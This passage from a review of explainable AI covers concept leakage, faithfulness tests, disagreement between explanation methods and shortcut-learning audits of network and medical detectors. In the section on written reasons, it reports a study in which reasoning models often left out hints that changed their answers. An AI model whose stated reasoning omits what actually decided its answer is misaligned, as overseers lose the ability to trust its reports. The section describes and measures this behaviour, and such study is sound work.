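| Total | | | 0.3 | −2.4 |
| **Risk of cancer** | | | **57%** | **8%** |

With a heatmap, the radiologist could have seen that the model was using the vessel, but would have had to guess how much the vessel affected the result. The correction shows the exact effect, although a mistaken correction would change the estimated risk just as much.

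### Hidden information in the concepts

A concept can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem called *leakage*. For example, a model might give spiky nodules a value of 0.9 in scans from a cancer centre and 0.8 in scans from elsewhere. A radiologist would read both as "spiky", but the second part of the model could use the difference to work out where the patient was scanned. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the diagnosis as

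$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another, *Y* is the diagnosis, $C_i$ is the true finding and $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's version of it. Estimating the findings accurately does not rule this out. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one simple classifier on the true findings and another on the model's versions. If the classifier with the model's versions predicts the diagnosis better, they must contain something extra.

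Leakage also makes corrections unreliable, because replacing 0.9 with "yes" removes information that the model was using. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by replacing all the estimated concepts with the true ones. A model that uses only what the concepts mean should do at least as well as before, while one that relies on hidden information may do worse. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but the existing LF-CBM model leaked strongly.

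Developers can reduce leakage by passing on only yes-or-no findings, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. But if the list of findings leaves out something important, the diagnosis can become much less accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage can be acceptable for this reason. So for images, the choice of concepts can bring back the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Rudin disputes.

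### A test in obstetric ultrasound

Few studies have tested concept bottleneck models with the people meant to use them. Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, and only two used these models. One of the two, *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adapted a design from *Explainable fetal ultrasound quality assessment with progressive concept bottleneck models* (Lin, Feragen and colleagues, 2022).

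Clinicians estimate a baby's growth by measuring the head, abdomen and thigh bone on ultrasound images. Each image must show the right cross-section, known as a standard plane. One model outlines the anatomy, then grades properties such as symmetry and magnification, and uses those grades to judge whether the image meets the standard. A clinician could see from the grades that the image needs more magnification and adjust the scan.

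Bashir and colleagues trained and tested the model on 9,352 images, then ran it on videos of 100 new scans from two Danish hospitals. Its overall accuracy on the older images was 96.3%, but nearly two thirds of the full image set showed unrelated anatomy, which the model recognised perfectly. When it accepted an image as a standard view of the head, it was right only 57% of the time.

Experts compared the images the model selected as best from the new videos with the ones clinicians had chosen. They rated the two equal in 53% of votes and otherwise split almost evenly. Two experts also checked the explanations on 120 images and agreed with all of the model's property grades in 74% of cases. Then 46 clinicians from six hospitals reviewed 12 examples each and found the explanations useful 75% of the time. Trainees found them useful least often, at 67%.

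The clinicians could not change a grade and see the result, so the study did not test the main advantage of a concept bottleneck. The last stage is a small neural network that receives graded scores, so leakage is possible and the stage is hard to follow. Bashir and colleagues did not measure whether the feedback led to better scans or patient outcomes.

A trial registered as Veeva's *Human AI collaborative intelligence for improving fetal flow management* is designed to test how explainable AI feedback affects clinicians' judgements of fetal blood flow images. It randomly assigns 92 clinicians to receive this feedback or none. No group receives AI feedback without explanations, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the explanations.

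## Do explanations show what the model actually did?

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has the correct explanation to compare with. An engineer who already knew why a neural network had flagged a pump would not need an explanation. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, usually by changing the input or the model and checking whether the result fits the explanation. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) states that no known test is valid in every case.

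### Deleting the important inputs

The *deletion test* removes inputs one by one, starting with the highest-scored, and reruns the model each time. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall quickly. In the pump example, the alarm had a risk of 0.70, with Shapley values of 0.40 for vibration and 0.20 for temperature. Resetting vibration to its healthy value first cuts the risk to 0.20, and resetting temperature as well cuts it to 0.10. An explanation that ranked temperature first would do worse, because the first reset would cut the risk only to 0.40.

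One simple way to turn this into a score is to average the outputs along the way:

$$\text{deletion score} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

Here *d* is the number of inputs and $x^{(k)}$ is the case after the top *k* inputs are removed. Ranking vibration first gives (0.70 + 0.20 + 0.10)/3 = 0.33, and ranking temperature first gives 0.40. A lower score is better. The *insertion test* instead starts from something like a blurred image and adds the highest-scored parts first, so a higher score is better.

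In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) ran a deletion test on four neural networks. Two detected Android malware, one detected malicious PDF files, and one looked for vulnerabilities in source code. The researchers also ran each explanation technique three times on the same cases and counted how many of the top inputs stayed the same.

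| Technique | Average deletion score | Top inputs shared between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | 100% |
| LRP, which traces the output back through the layers | 0.45 | 100% |
| LIME | 0.58 | 35% |
| Plain gradients | 0.60 | 100% |
| LEMNA, a relative of LIME designed for security | 0.70 | 29% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.82 | 28% |

LIME, LEMNA and Kernel SHAP rely on randomly altered copies of the input, so their results vary between runs. On the detector that reads raw Android code, which can have over 500,000 inputs per app, two runs of Kernel SHAP shared less than 1% of their top 50 inputs, so an analyst who reloaded the page would see an almost entirely new list of reasons. Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME only 500 copies, a tenth of what Ribeiro and colleagues used, so more copies would probably make the lists steadier. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*,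 also found that techniques that work back through the network did better than LIME and SHAP at finding relevant inputs, but a company that buys a detector without access to its internals cannot use those techniques.

A serious weakness of the deletion test is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If a program covers part of an X-ray with a grey square, the output might fall because the square hides important evidence or because the training images had no grey squares. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) discusses this problem at length. One remedy is to retrain the model without the deleted inputs, but the test then applies to a different model, and a hospital usually can't retrain a product it has bought.

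Techniques can also score well without being faithful. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd heatmap method that beat leading methods on existing measures. More recent work has started to optimise explanations directly for the tests, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does with the insertion and deletion curves. This should improve scores, but a score is weaker evidence when the method was built to maximise it. A high insertion score shows that the selected pixels are enough to produce the output, but the network might process them differently when the rest of the image is missing, so *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines what happens inside the network.

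### The same alarm against worn pumps

The deletion test also needs a replacement value for each deleted input, and the choice can determine which explanation scores best. For example, the engineer could take the replacement values from worn pumps that are still running instead of from a healthy one. Worn pumps already vibrate a lot, and the model gives them a risk of 0.40.

| Vibration | Temperature | Failure risk |
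|---|---|---|
| Worn pump | Worn pump | 0.40 |
| Actual | Worn pump | 0.50 |
| Worn pump | Actual | 0.60 |
| Actual | Actual | 0.70 |

Vibration now adds 0.10 and temperature adds 0.20, regardless of their order. Compared with a healthy pump, vibration added 0.40 and temperature added 0.20. The ranking has reversed, although the model, the pump and the alarm are the same. This could lead an engineer to check the cooling first instead of the bearings.

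The two readings no longer reinforce each other, so occlusion and Shapley values give identical scores here. Trying several techniques and finding that they agree would therefore not have warned the engineer about the reference. The deletion test doesn't settle the matter either, because each ranking wins when the test uses its own reference:

| Deleted readings replaced with | Score if vibration ranks first | Score if temperature ranks first |
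|---|---|---|
| Healthy values | **0.33** | 0.40 |
| Worn-pump values | 0.57 | **0.53** |

Both explanations are valid, as they were when the engineer compared the pump with last week's readings. But a screen that shows "temperature: 0.20" without naming the comparison can mislead operators. *Back to the Baseline* cites an earlier study in which the ranking of six techniques on deletion and insertion tests changed with the replacement value. The paper's own broader tests only partly confirmed this, so other factors also affect the results.

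### Randomising the model

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. A neural network stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. If replacing the weights with random numbers leaves the heatmap the same, the heatmap can't be showing what the network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this on several image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the layers one after another, starting nearest the output, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network to memorise them. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels, since the two have learned different things.

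Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. *Guided backpropagation*, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed the first test. Its heatmaps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. On a chest X-ray, a method like this might outline the heart and ribs and look convincing while revealing nothing about the diagnosis.

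Randomising the top layers quickly scrambled which pixels integrated gradients marked as evidence for or against the answer, but a bird in one photograph remained recognisable through several more rounds of randomisation. Each pixel's score also depends on how much it differs from the reference image, so the picture remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless. Someone judging by eye could conclude that a random network had detected the bird.

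Passing the test proves little. A program that coloured pixels at random would also pass, because its heatmaps would differ every time. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat these checks as necessary but not sufficient. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) reports that techniques that work by removing inputs reliably pass. This rules out one kind of failure, but the problems with references and unnatural inputs remain.

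Failing the test may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the correct answer, guided backpropagation passed. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) adds that randomising the weights may not change the model's behaviour enough to change a good explanation. The original result is still a strong reason not to judge heatmaps by eye, but a weaker reason to reject a particular technique for every use.

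### When techniques disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them used more than one explanation technique, and 21 had often seen techniques disagree about the same output. Most cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the output. They paid less attention to the size of the scores because techniques use different scales.

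Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation techniques on four datasets. For a network that predicted defendants' COMPAS risk ratings from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of techniques sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

The methods agreed both most and least on images. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed on about 95% of the most important patches. The pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, were almost uncorrelated (0.001). The size of the regions being ranked probably matters, because a few large patches leave much less room for disagreement than thousands of pixels.

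Security tools have the same problem. For the source-code detector, Warnecke and colleagues found that every technique gave a different list of the ten most important features. In one program with a memory error, integrated gradients highlighted a command that fills memory with characters. LIME highlighted a later command that copies the data, and scored the first command as evidence against an error. A developer who trusted either technique without reading the code could waste time on the wrong line.

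Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 people, most of whom had used such techniques, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite technique, or didn't know how to choose. Kernel SHAP was the most popular technique, chosen in two thirds of the disagreements that included it. But it had the worst deletion score in the security tests, so popularity is a poor guide to which technique to trust.

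*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* points out that faithful techniques can disagree because they calculate importance differently. For the original pump, occlusion gave scores of 0.50 and 0.30, while Shapley values gave 0.40 and 0.20, and both describe the model accurately. An operator can ignore differences like this, but a disagreement over which reading ranks highest, or whether it raises or lowers the risk, could change what the operator does.

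*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation techniques agree more often. Operators would then see fewer conflicting explanations, but two techniques can agree and both be misleading, as with the worn pumps. Bhusal and colleagues also warn that attackers can manipulate explanations.

### What a score cannot tell an engineer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot generally show how a small change in an input would affect a model's output. An engineer who sees a high score for temperature therefore can't safely assume that cooling the pump slightly would lower the risk.

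Imagine three models that use only temperature. The reference is 50°C and the actual reading is 80°C.

| Model | Risk at 50°C | Risk at 78°C | Risk at 80°C | Score for temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Flat | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Falling | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Cooling the pump by two degrees would lower the first model's output, leave the second's unchanged and raise the third's. All three have the same score, because the score depends only on the total difference in output between 50°C and 80°C.

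The theorem covers any technique with two properties. *Completeness* means that the scores sum to the change from the reference. *Linearity* means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each score depends only on that input's own function. The proof also needs two assumptions:

- The reading can vary continuously around its actual value, and the reference includes values outside the range the engineer is asking about. In the example, 50°C is well outside 78–82°C.
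- The model belongs to a family flexible enough to behave in any given way near the actual reading and still bend elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition, but linear formulas do not.

Under these assumptions, for any score and any behaviour near the reading, some model in the family has both. Suppose the engineer uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours. *Sensitivity* is the chance of recognising one behaviour when it is present, and *specificity* is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the other is present. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in the worst case,

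$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Flipping a coin already achieves a total of 1, so the score guarantees no improvement on guessing.

The worst case in the proof might be rare among models produced by real training. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved one input up and down by up to 10% of its range, recorded how the output changed, and tested whether the explanation scores predicted the change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, probably because they use the model's behaviour near the input being explained, but no method worked well on the images.

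This is strong evidence against using SHAP scores as advice about what to change, but it doesn't show that the scores divide the rise from the reference incorrectly. An engineer who wants to know what happens at 78°C can instead enter 78°C and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough repeated runs will always answer some questions of this kind, although the number needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs. In their example, testing whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs.

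### Do written reasons mention what mattered?

Researchers can test a language model's written reasons by asking it the same question with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and the questions were multiple-choice, so these rates may not apply to a current security or medical tool. But they show that even reasoning written before the answer can leave out what decided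 the answer.

A security team could run a similar test on its own tool, for example by taking 50 past alarms, changing only the severity label from "low" to "high", and asking for new verdicts. If 20 verdicts change and only 5 of those reports mention the label, the tool has disclosed the label's influence in 25% of the cases where it mattered. An analyst could check every fact in the other 15 reports and still not learn that the label changed the verdict.

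Deletion works on text too. With the agent built by Eilertsen and colleagues, a tester could remove the failed logins for "daryl" from the summary and ask for the verdict again. If the verdict changes, the logins mattered, but if it stays "malicious", they may still have contributed, because the other evidence might be enough on its own.

### Pointing to the right place

An explanation may help an operator even if it doesn't perfectly reflect what the model did. A radiologist who checks the area a heatmap highlights and finds a nodule has evidence from the X-ray itself, even if the network was reacting to something else. So it also matters how often explanations highlight the right place.

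Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven heatmap techniques with radiologists' markings for ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and a separate group did the same to show how well humans agree. The main measure was

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area inside both outlines}}{\text{area inside either outline}}$$

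This overlap measure is strict. If a heatmap highlights a 6-centimetre square around a nodule that fills a 2-centimetre square, the overlap is only 4/36, or 0.11, although the radiologist would look in the right area. Saporta and colleagues therefore also counted "hits", cases where the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM did best overall, but in the preprint its overlap was on average 27% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where overlap was 76% lower and the hit rate was 66% lower. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may partly explain this, since small findings had some of the largest gaps. But for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56% higher than the radiologists'.

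The network detected pacemakers, tubes and other devices well (AUC 0.97), but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the device only 36% of the time. Either Grad-CAM misrepresented the network, or the network recognised these X-rays by something other than the device, in which case a faithful heatmap would also miss the device. Saporta and colleagues point out that their results cannot distinguish between the two.

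Studies that count agreement with experts as success can penalize faithful explanations, because a network may rely on something no expert would name. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 heatmaps of correctly classified X-rays an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. Kalakoti and colleagues counted agreement with analysts' preferred inputs as a sign of reliability, though they measured faithfulness separately. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* acknowledges that highlighting sensible anatomy does not establish that a model uses it.

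When operators use an explanation to find a problem, though, agreement with experts is the right measure, and some results are good. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the lesion in 91% of cases, with an average overlap of 0.72. Warnecke and colleagues found that the highest-scoring instructions in GoldDream, a family of Android malware, came from the part that intercepts texts and phone calls and sends records of them to an outside server. An analyst could read that code and confirm what it did without trusting the scores.

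This defence works better for confirming alarms than for dismissing them. If a radiologist finds nothing at the bright spot, the alarm could be false, or the heatmap could have highlighted the wrong place. Even in the lung CT study, the brightest point missed the lesion about one time in eleven.

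## Can explanations reveal a faulty detector before it is used?

*Shortcut learning* happens when a model scores well in testing by relying on a clue that will be absent or misleading in practice. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions an image model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo. Developers usually set aside part of the training collection for testing, so the test photos carry the tag too and the score stays high, as with the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records.

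A developer or auditor who studied explanations of the horse model might notice the tag before anyone used the model. Developers and auditors, unlike operators, can spend days on one detector and run experiments to check what the explanations suggest.

### Imitating a detector with a small tree

A *surrogate* is a simple model that developers train to imitate a complicated one. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a program called Trustee that makes surrogate decision trees for network detectors. It needs only a set of inputs and the detector's output for each. With the suggested starting settings, it works as follows:

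1. Run the detector on all the data and record its outputs.
2. Draw a random 30% of the cases and train a tree on part of this sample to predict the detector's outputs.
3. Try the tree on the rest of the sample. Wherever it disagrees with the detector, add an extra copy of the case to the data, so that later trees see more of the difficult cases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 fifty times and keep the tree that best matches the detector.
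5. Prune this tree to the ten branches that handle the most cases.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ten times and output the tree that agrees most with the others.

The last step guards against choosing a tree distorted by an unrepresentative sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times on one detector without this step, a few of the trees agreed with the rest on only about 80% of cases.

Trustee also reports the tree's *fidelity*, which is how closely its outputs match the detector's. For detectors that sort cases into classes, the measure is

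$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where *P* is the share of the tree's alarms that the detector also raised, and *R* is the share of the detector's alarms that the tree also raised. If the detector flags 100 connections, and the tree flags 90 of those plus 30 others, then *P* is 0.75, *R* is 0.90 and the fidelity is 0.82. The true answers play no part in this calculation, so a tree can have perfect fidelity to a terrible detector.

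If a decision tree with only a few inputs matches the detector's output almost perfectly, the detector may have learned a shortcut. The task could also be easy, so someone who understands the data has to look at which inputs the tree uses.

### A VPN detector and the first 128 bytes

One detector that Jacobs and colleagues examined was a neural network that identifies traffic from a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection. It reads the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, and its published test results were close to 100%. Trustee produced a decision tree that used only bytes 43, 47 and 49 but matched all the neural network's decisions on the test cases.

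These three bytes reflected how someone had recorded the traffic. The recordings without a VPN all included an Ethernet header, a block of addressing information, but about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked one, which shifted the position of all the data that followed. In most VPN recordings, byte 49 was a protocol number, either 6 or 17. In recordings with the header, it was part of a computer's hardware address and could be anything from 0 to 255. Checking whether byte 49 was at most 17 therefore separated nearly all the VPN and non-VPN recordings, and the other two bytes dealt with the exceptions.

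Jacobs and colleagues then changed those three bytes in the VPN recordings to imitate ordinary traffic. If the network worked like the tree, it would now get every VPN recording wrong. They also altered longer stretches. Unlike the earlier F1 scores, those below compare the network's outputs with the true answers.

| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
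| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Changing the three bytes did not affect the network's performance, because it could use other shortcuts nearby. When the first 128 bytes were altered, the network did little better than random guessing, although the other five sixths of the input was intact.

The tree had exposed a real fault. If three bytes of recording details are enough to get the right answers, a high test score is no evidence that the network can recognise a VPN. But the tree did not fully describe the network, even with a fidelity of 1.00. A developer who deleted only those three bytes would have had an equally bad detector.

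### The Heartbleed detector

Jacobs and colleagues studied a random forest trained on a popular public dataset of attacks. Some of these attacks exploit Heartbleed, a software flaw that lets an attacker send a server a short message, claim that it is much longer, and get a reply padded with private data from the server's memory. The model scored perfectly on Heartbleed attacks, but the test data contained only three of them.

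The unpruned tree for this detector had 899 nodes. Pruned to three branches, it identified Heartbleed by the size of the largest packet the server sent back, which seems sensible because the attack produces oversized replies. When the researchers removed that input, the next best clue was the total time between the server's packets, which was unusually long because the simulated attacker had never closed the connection between messages.

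Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool, closing each connection once the server had replied, as a real attacker could. The detector caught none of them. The packets were about as large as before, so the pruned tree would presumably have caught the attacks, and someone who read only the tree's first test could have felt reassured. The researchers found the fault because they kept looking and then tried out what they had found.

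### Other audits of network detectors

A third detector, nPrintML, takes 4,480 individual bits of network packets as inputs and had an F1 of 0.999. Its tree relied on a counter in each packet that depends partly on the sender's operating system and distance. In the training data, the attackers were outside the network and the harmless users were inside, so the counter could be used to tell them apart. The researchers removed it, along with other prominent inputs, until a single header field remained, and the retrained model still had an F1 of 0.990.

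They also tried the original nPrintML on 12 hours of traffic from their own campus. Its average F1 was 0.28, and it identified none of the 1,344 attempted denial-of-service attacks. Another intrusion detector had supplied the labels, so some may be wrong, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain why nPrintML missed every one of these attacks.

Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues summarised audits of nine published models for network tasks, including these three, in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (January 2025). They judged that none could be trusted outside its original data, and traced every fault to how people had collected, generated, represented or used the training data. The group includes Trustee's developers, and it could audit only models with public code and data, so the results don't show how common such faults are. But the models were not obscure,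 as the papers describing them had between 32 and 4,209 citations.

### COVID-19 X-rays

Medical models can learn shortcuts from the way developers assemble their data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined several models proposed for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The models did worse on new datasets, so the researchers used heatmaps, computer-generated changes to the images and manual edits to investigate why. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The researchers' department at the University of Washington, the Allen School (2021), also lists the patient's position as a shortcut.

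Such shortcuts can produce high test scores. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) imitated the shortage of data early in the pandemic by combining 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, none showing COVID-19, with 535 from a newer online collection that contained all the positive cases. Their test set had 70 positive and 70 negative images, and 45 of the negatives came from the older source. A program that could only recognise the source, and called everything from the newer collection COVID-19, would have been right on 82% of the test images.

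Their actual model scored 88.6%, but on images from the newer collection it raised false alarms for 10 of the 25 patients without COVID-19 (40%). The model was built on a larger one that represents X-rays as lists of numbers, and the researchers traced which parts of two images made their lists similar. For pairs of COVID-19 patients, the similarity came from text-like annotations on both X-rays. This analysis did not require knowing where the images came from, so a developer who had lost track of the sources could still have used it to spot the problem.

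### Two industrial cases

In *Right on Time* (2024), Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues recorded sensor data from a real production line that presses metal parts. The line ran at different speeds, which changed the shape of the sensor curve but not the quality of the parts. In the training data, the speed happened to indicate which runs were defective. A neural network trained on these data reached only 66% accuracy on test runs where speed no longer indicated defects, compared with 95% for one trained without this clue.

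Integrated gradients showed the network concentrating on two stretches of the curve that an expert knew were irrelevant. Kraus and colleagues marked these stretches and retrained the network to minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_t (a_t e_t)^2$$

where $e_t$ is the explanation's score for time *t*, $a_t$ is 1 inside the marked stretches and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy rose to 78%, but new explanations showed the network using other wrong parts of the curve. Marking those as well raised it to 82%. As with the VPN detector, blocking one shortcut had sent the model to the next.

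Kauffmann and colleagues found a different kind of fault in a detector that compares product photographs with pictures of flawless items. Their explanations showed that it reacted to fine pixel noise in the background as well as to defects. They then simulated a plant switching to better software for shrinking its photographs, which smooths out this noise. The share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the pictures had improved. Blurring each photograph first almost entirely fixed the problem, and a developer could have added this step before installing the detector.

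### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all these cases, the researchers were already looking for a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well explanations work for someone who doesn't know which fault to look for. In one experiment, they trained networks to judge bone age from X-rays of children's hands. For some networks, they added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty, so the networks learned to rely on the tag. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

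When a test image contained the tag, heatmaps usually highlighted it, but they also tended to do so for normal networks that did not rely on it. Integrated gradients scored 0.67 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 for those that did not, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with a heatmap of the tag alone. Plain gradients scored 0.65 and 0.56. A highlighted tag therefore gives an auditor a reason to investigate but does not prove that the network uses a shortcut. When the test images lacked the tag, the heatmaps showed no clear sign of the shortcut, and they never reliably revealed the blur.

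Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend deploying a model that identifies dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warned about shortcuts | Faulty model, warned about shortcuts |
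|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The concept scores measured how much the output depended on ideas named in advance, such as stripes. Seeing these scores or heatmaps made people less keen on the faulty model than seeing only predictions. But a median of 3 is not a clear rejection, and people rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and concept scores.

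Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more evidence than people can see. For each of three shortcuts, they trained 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones, then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model it came from. On one set of simple images, the classifier was right 71% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the evidence exists, but the classifier was trained on examples of the shortcut it had to detect, and a developer who doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such examples.

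Even an accurate heatmap might not help experts spot a faulty detector, because some clues are invisible to them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites research in which models predicted patients' race from medical images in which human experts could see no sign of it.

### Automating the search

To look for unsuspected shortcuts, an auditor can group the heatmaps of many images by similarity and inspect a few typical patterns instead of thousands of pictures. Delzer and Bender tested one such method, SpRAy, on deliberately difficult data in which the shortcut almost always gave the right answer. SpRAy struggled when the features were complex or the exceptions very rare. Even so, methods that used explanations to correct the models generally did better than methods that did not. The most consistent one added counterfactual images to the training data to break the link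 between the shortcut and the answer.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives part of the auditor's job to AI agents. A separate program first splits the internal activity of a model that detects collapsed lungs into features. For each feature, an agent sees the five training X-rays that activate it most and rates it from 0 (genuine evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (an irrelevant clue). The agents can review far more features than a person has time for. However, their instructions list the kinds of clue to look for, such as medical devices, image borders and text, so the approach depends partly on someone anticipating the problem.

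### Testing at another site

Developers can test a detector on data from another site without guessing what shortcut it might have learned. The campus traffic would have revealed nPrintML's fault even if nobody had drawn a tree, and DeGrave and colleagues recommend outside testing for medical models. But a developer can't tell from a low score alone what to fix. The tree helped explain why nPrintML missed most port scans, in which an attacker probes a computer for openings. The model had learned to recognise these scans by the absence of a second packet, but most scans on the campus network included one.

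Organisations that have no second site, or too few failures there to learn from, can instead alter their own data in realistic ways, as the researchers did when they closed the Heartbleed connections and changed how the product photographs were shrunk. An explanation can suggest which alterations to try.

Testing at other hospitals can also miss a shortcut that exists everywhere. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so X-rays with this diagnosis frequently show a drain, whichever hospital they come from. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two large public datasets when the test left out images with drains. A model that relies on drains could pass tests at many hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. Testing on X-rays without drains would reveal the problem, but a developer has to think of drains first,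 and a heatmap that highlights one could help them do so.

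## Do explanations improve decisions on average?

Operators often have only minutes to judge an alarm, unlike auditors, who can spend days working out what a detector has learned. Dozens of experiments have tested whether explanations help people make such quick judgements. On average, people decide only slightly better when they see an explanation with the AI's answer than when they see the answer alone. Even when they score better overall with explanations, they can catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

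### Separating the explanation from the answer

Suppose people working alone get 70% of cases right, people who see only the AI's answer get 80%, and people who see the answer with an explanation get 81%. A study without the answer-only group would find a gain of 11 points. Readers might credit the explanations with the whole gain, although the explanations added only one point.

The AI-only comparison avoids this if the explanation is the only difference between the groups. If the group with explanations also sees the model's confidence, for example, researchers can't tell which of the two helped.

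### A small gain

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. The experiments used different tasks, so Haag expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary:

$$d = \frac{\text{average score with explanations} - \text{average score without}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

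If people average 75% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *d* of 0.09 means explanations raise the average to 75.9%, or about one more correct decision in every 110. The last column below shows where the same gain would move someone from the middle of the comparison group, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Gain (*d*) | 95% interval | Median performer moves to |
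|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 70th percentile |
| Explained AI against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 54th percentile |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 52nd percentile |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 61st percentile |

Most of the benefit of explained AI therefore seems to come from the AI's answers. The two main estimates draw on partly different experiments, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of how much the answers contribute.

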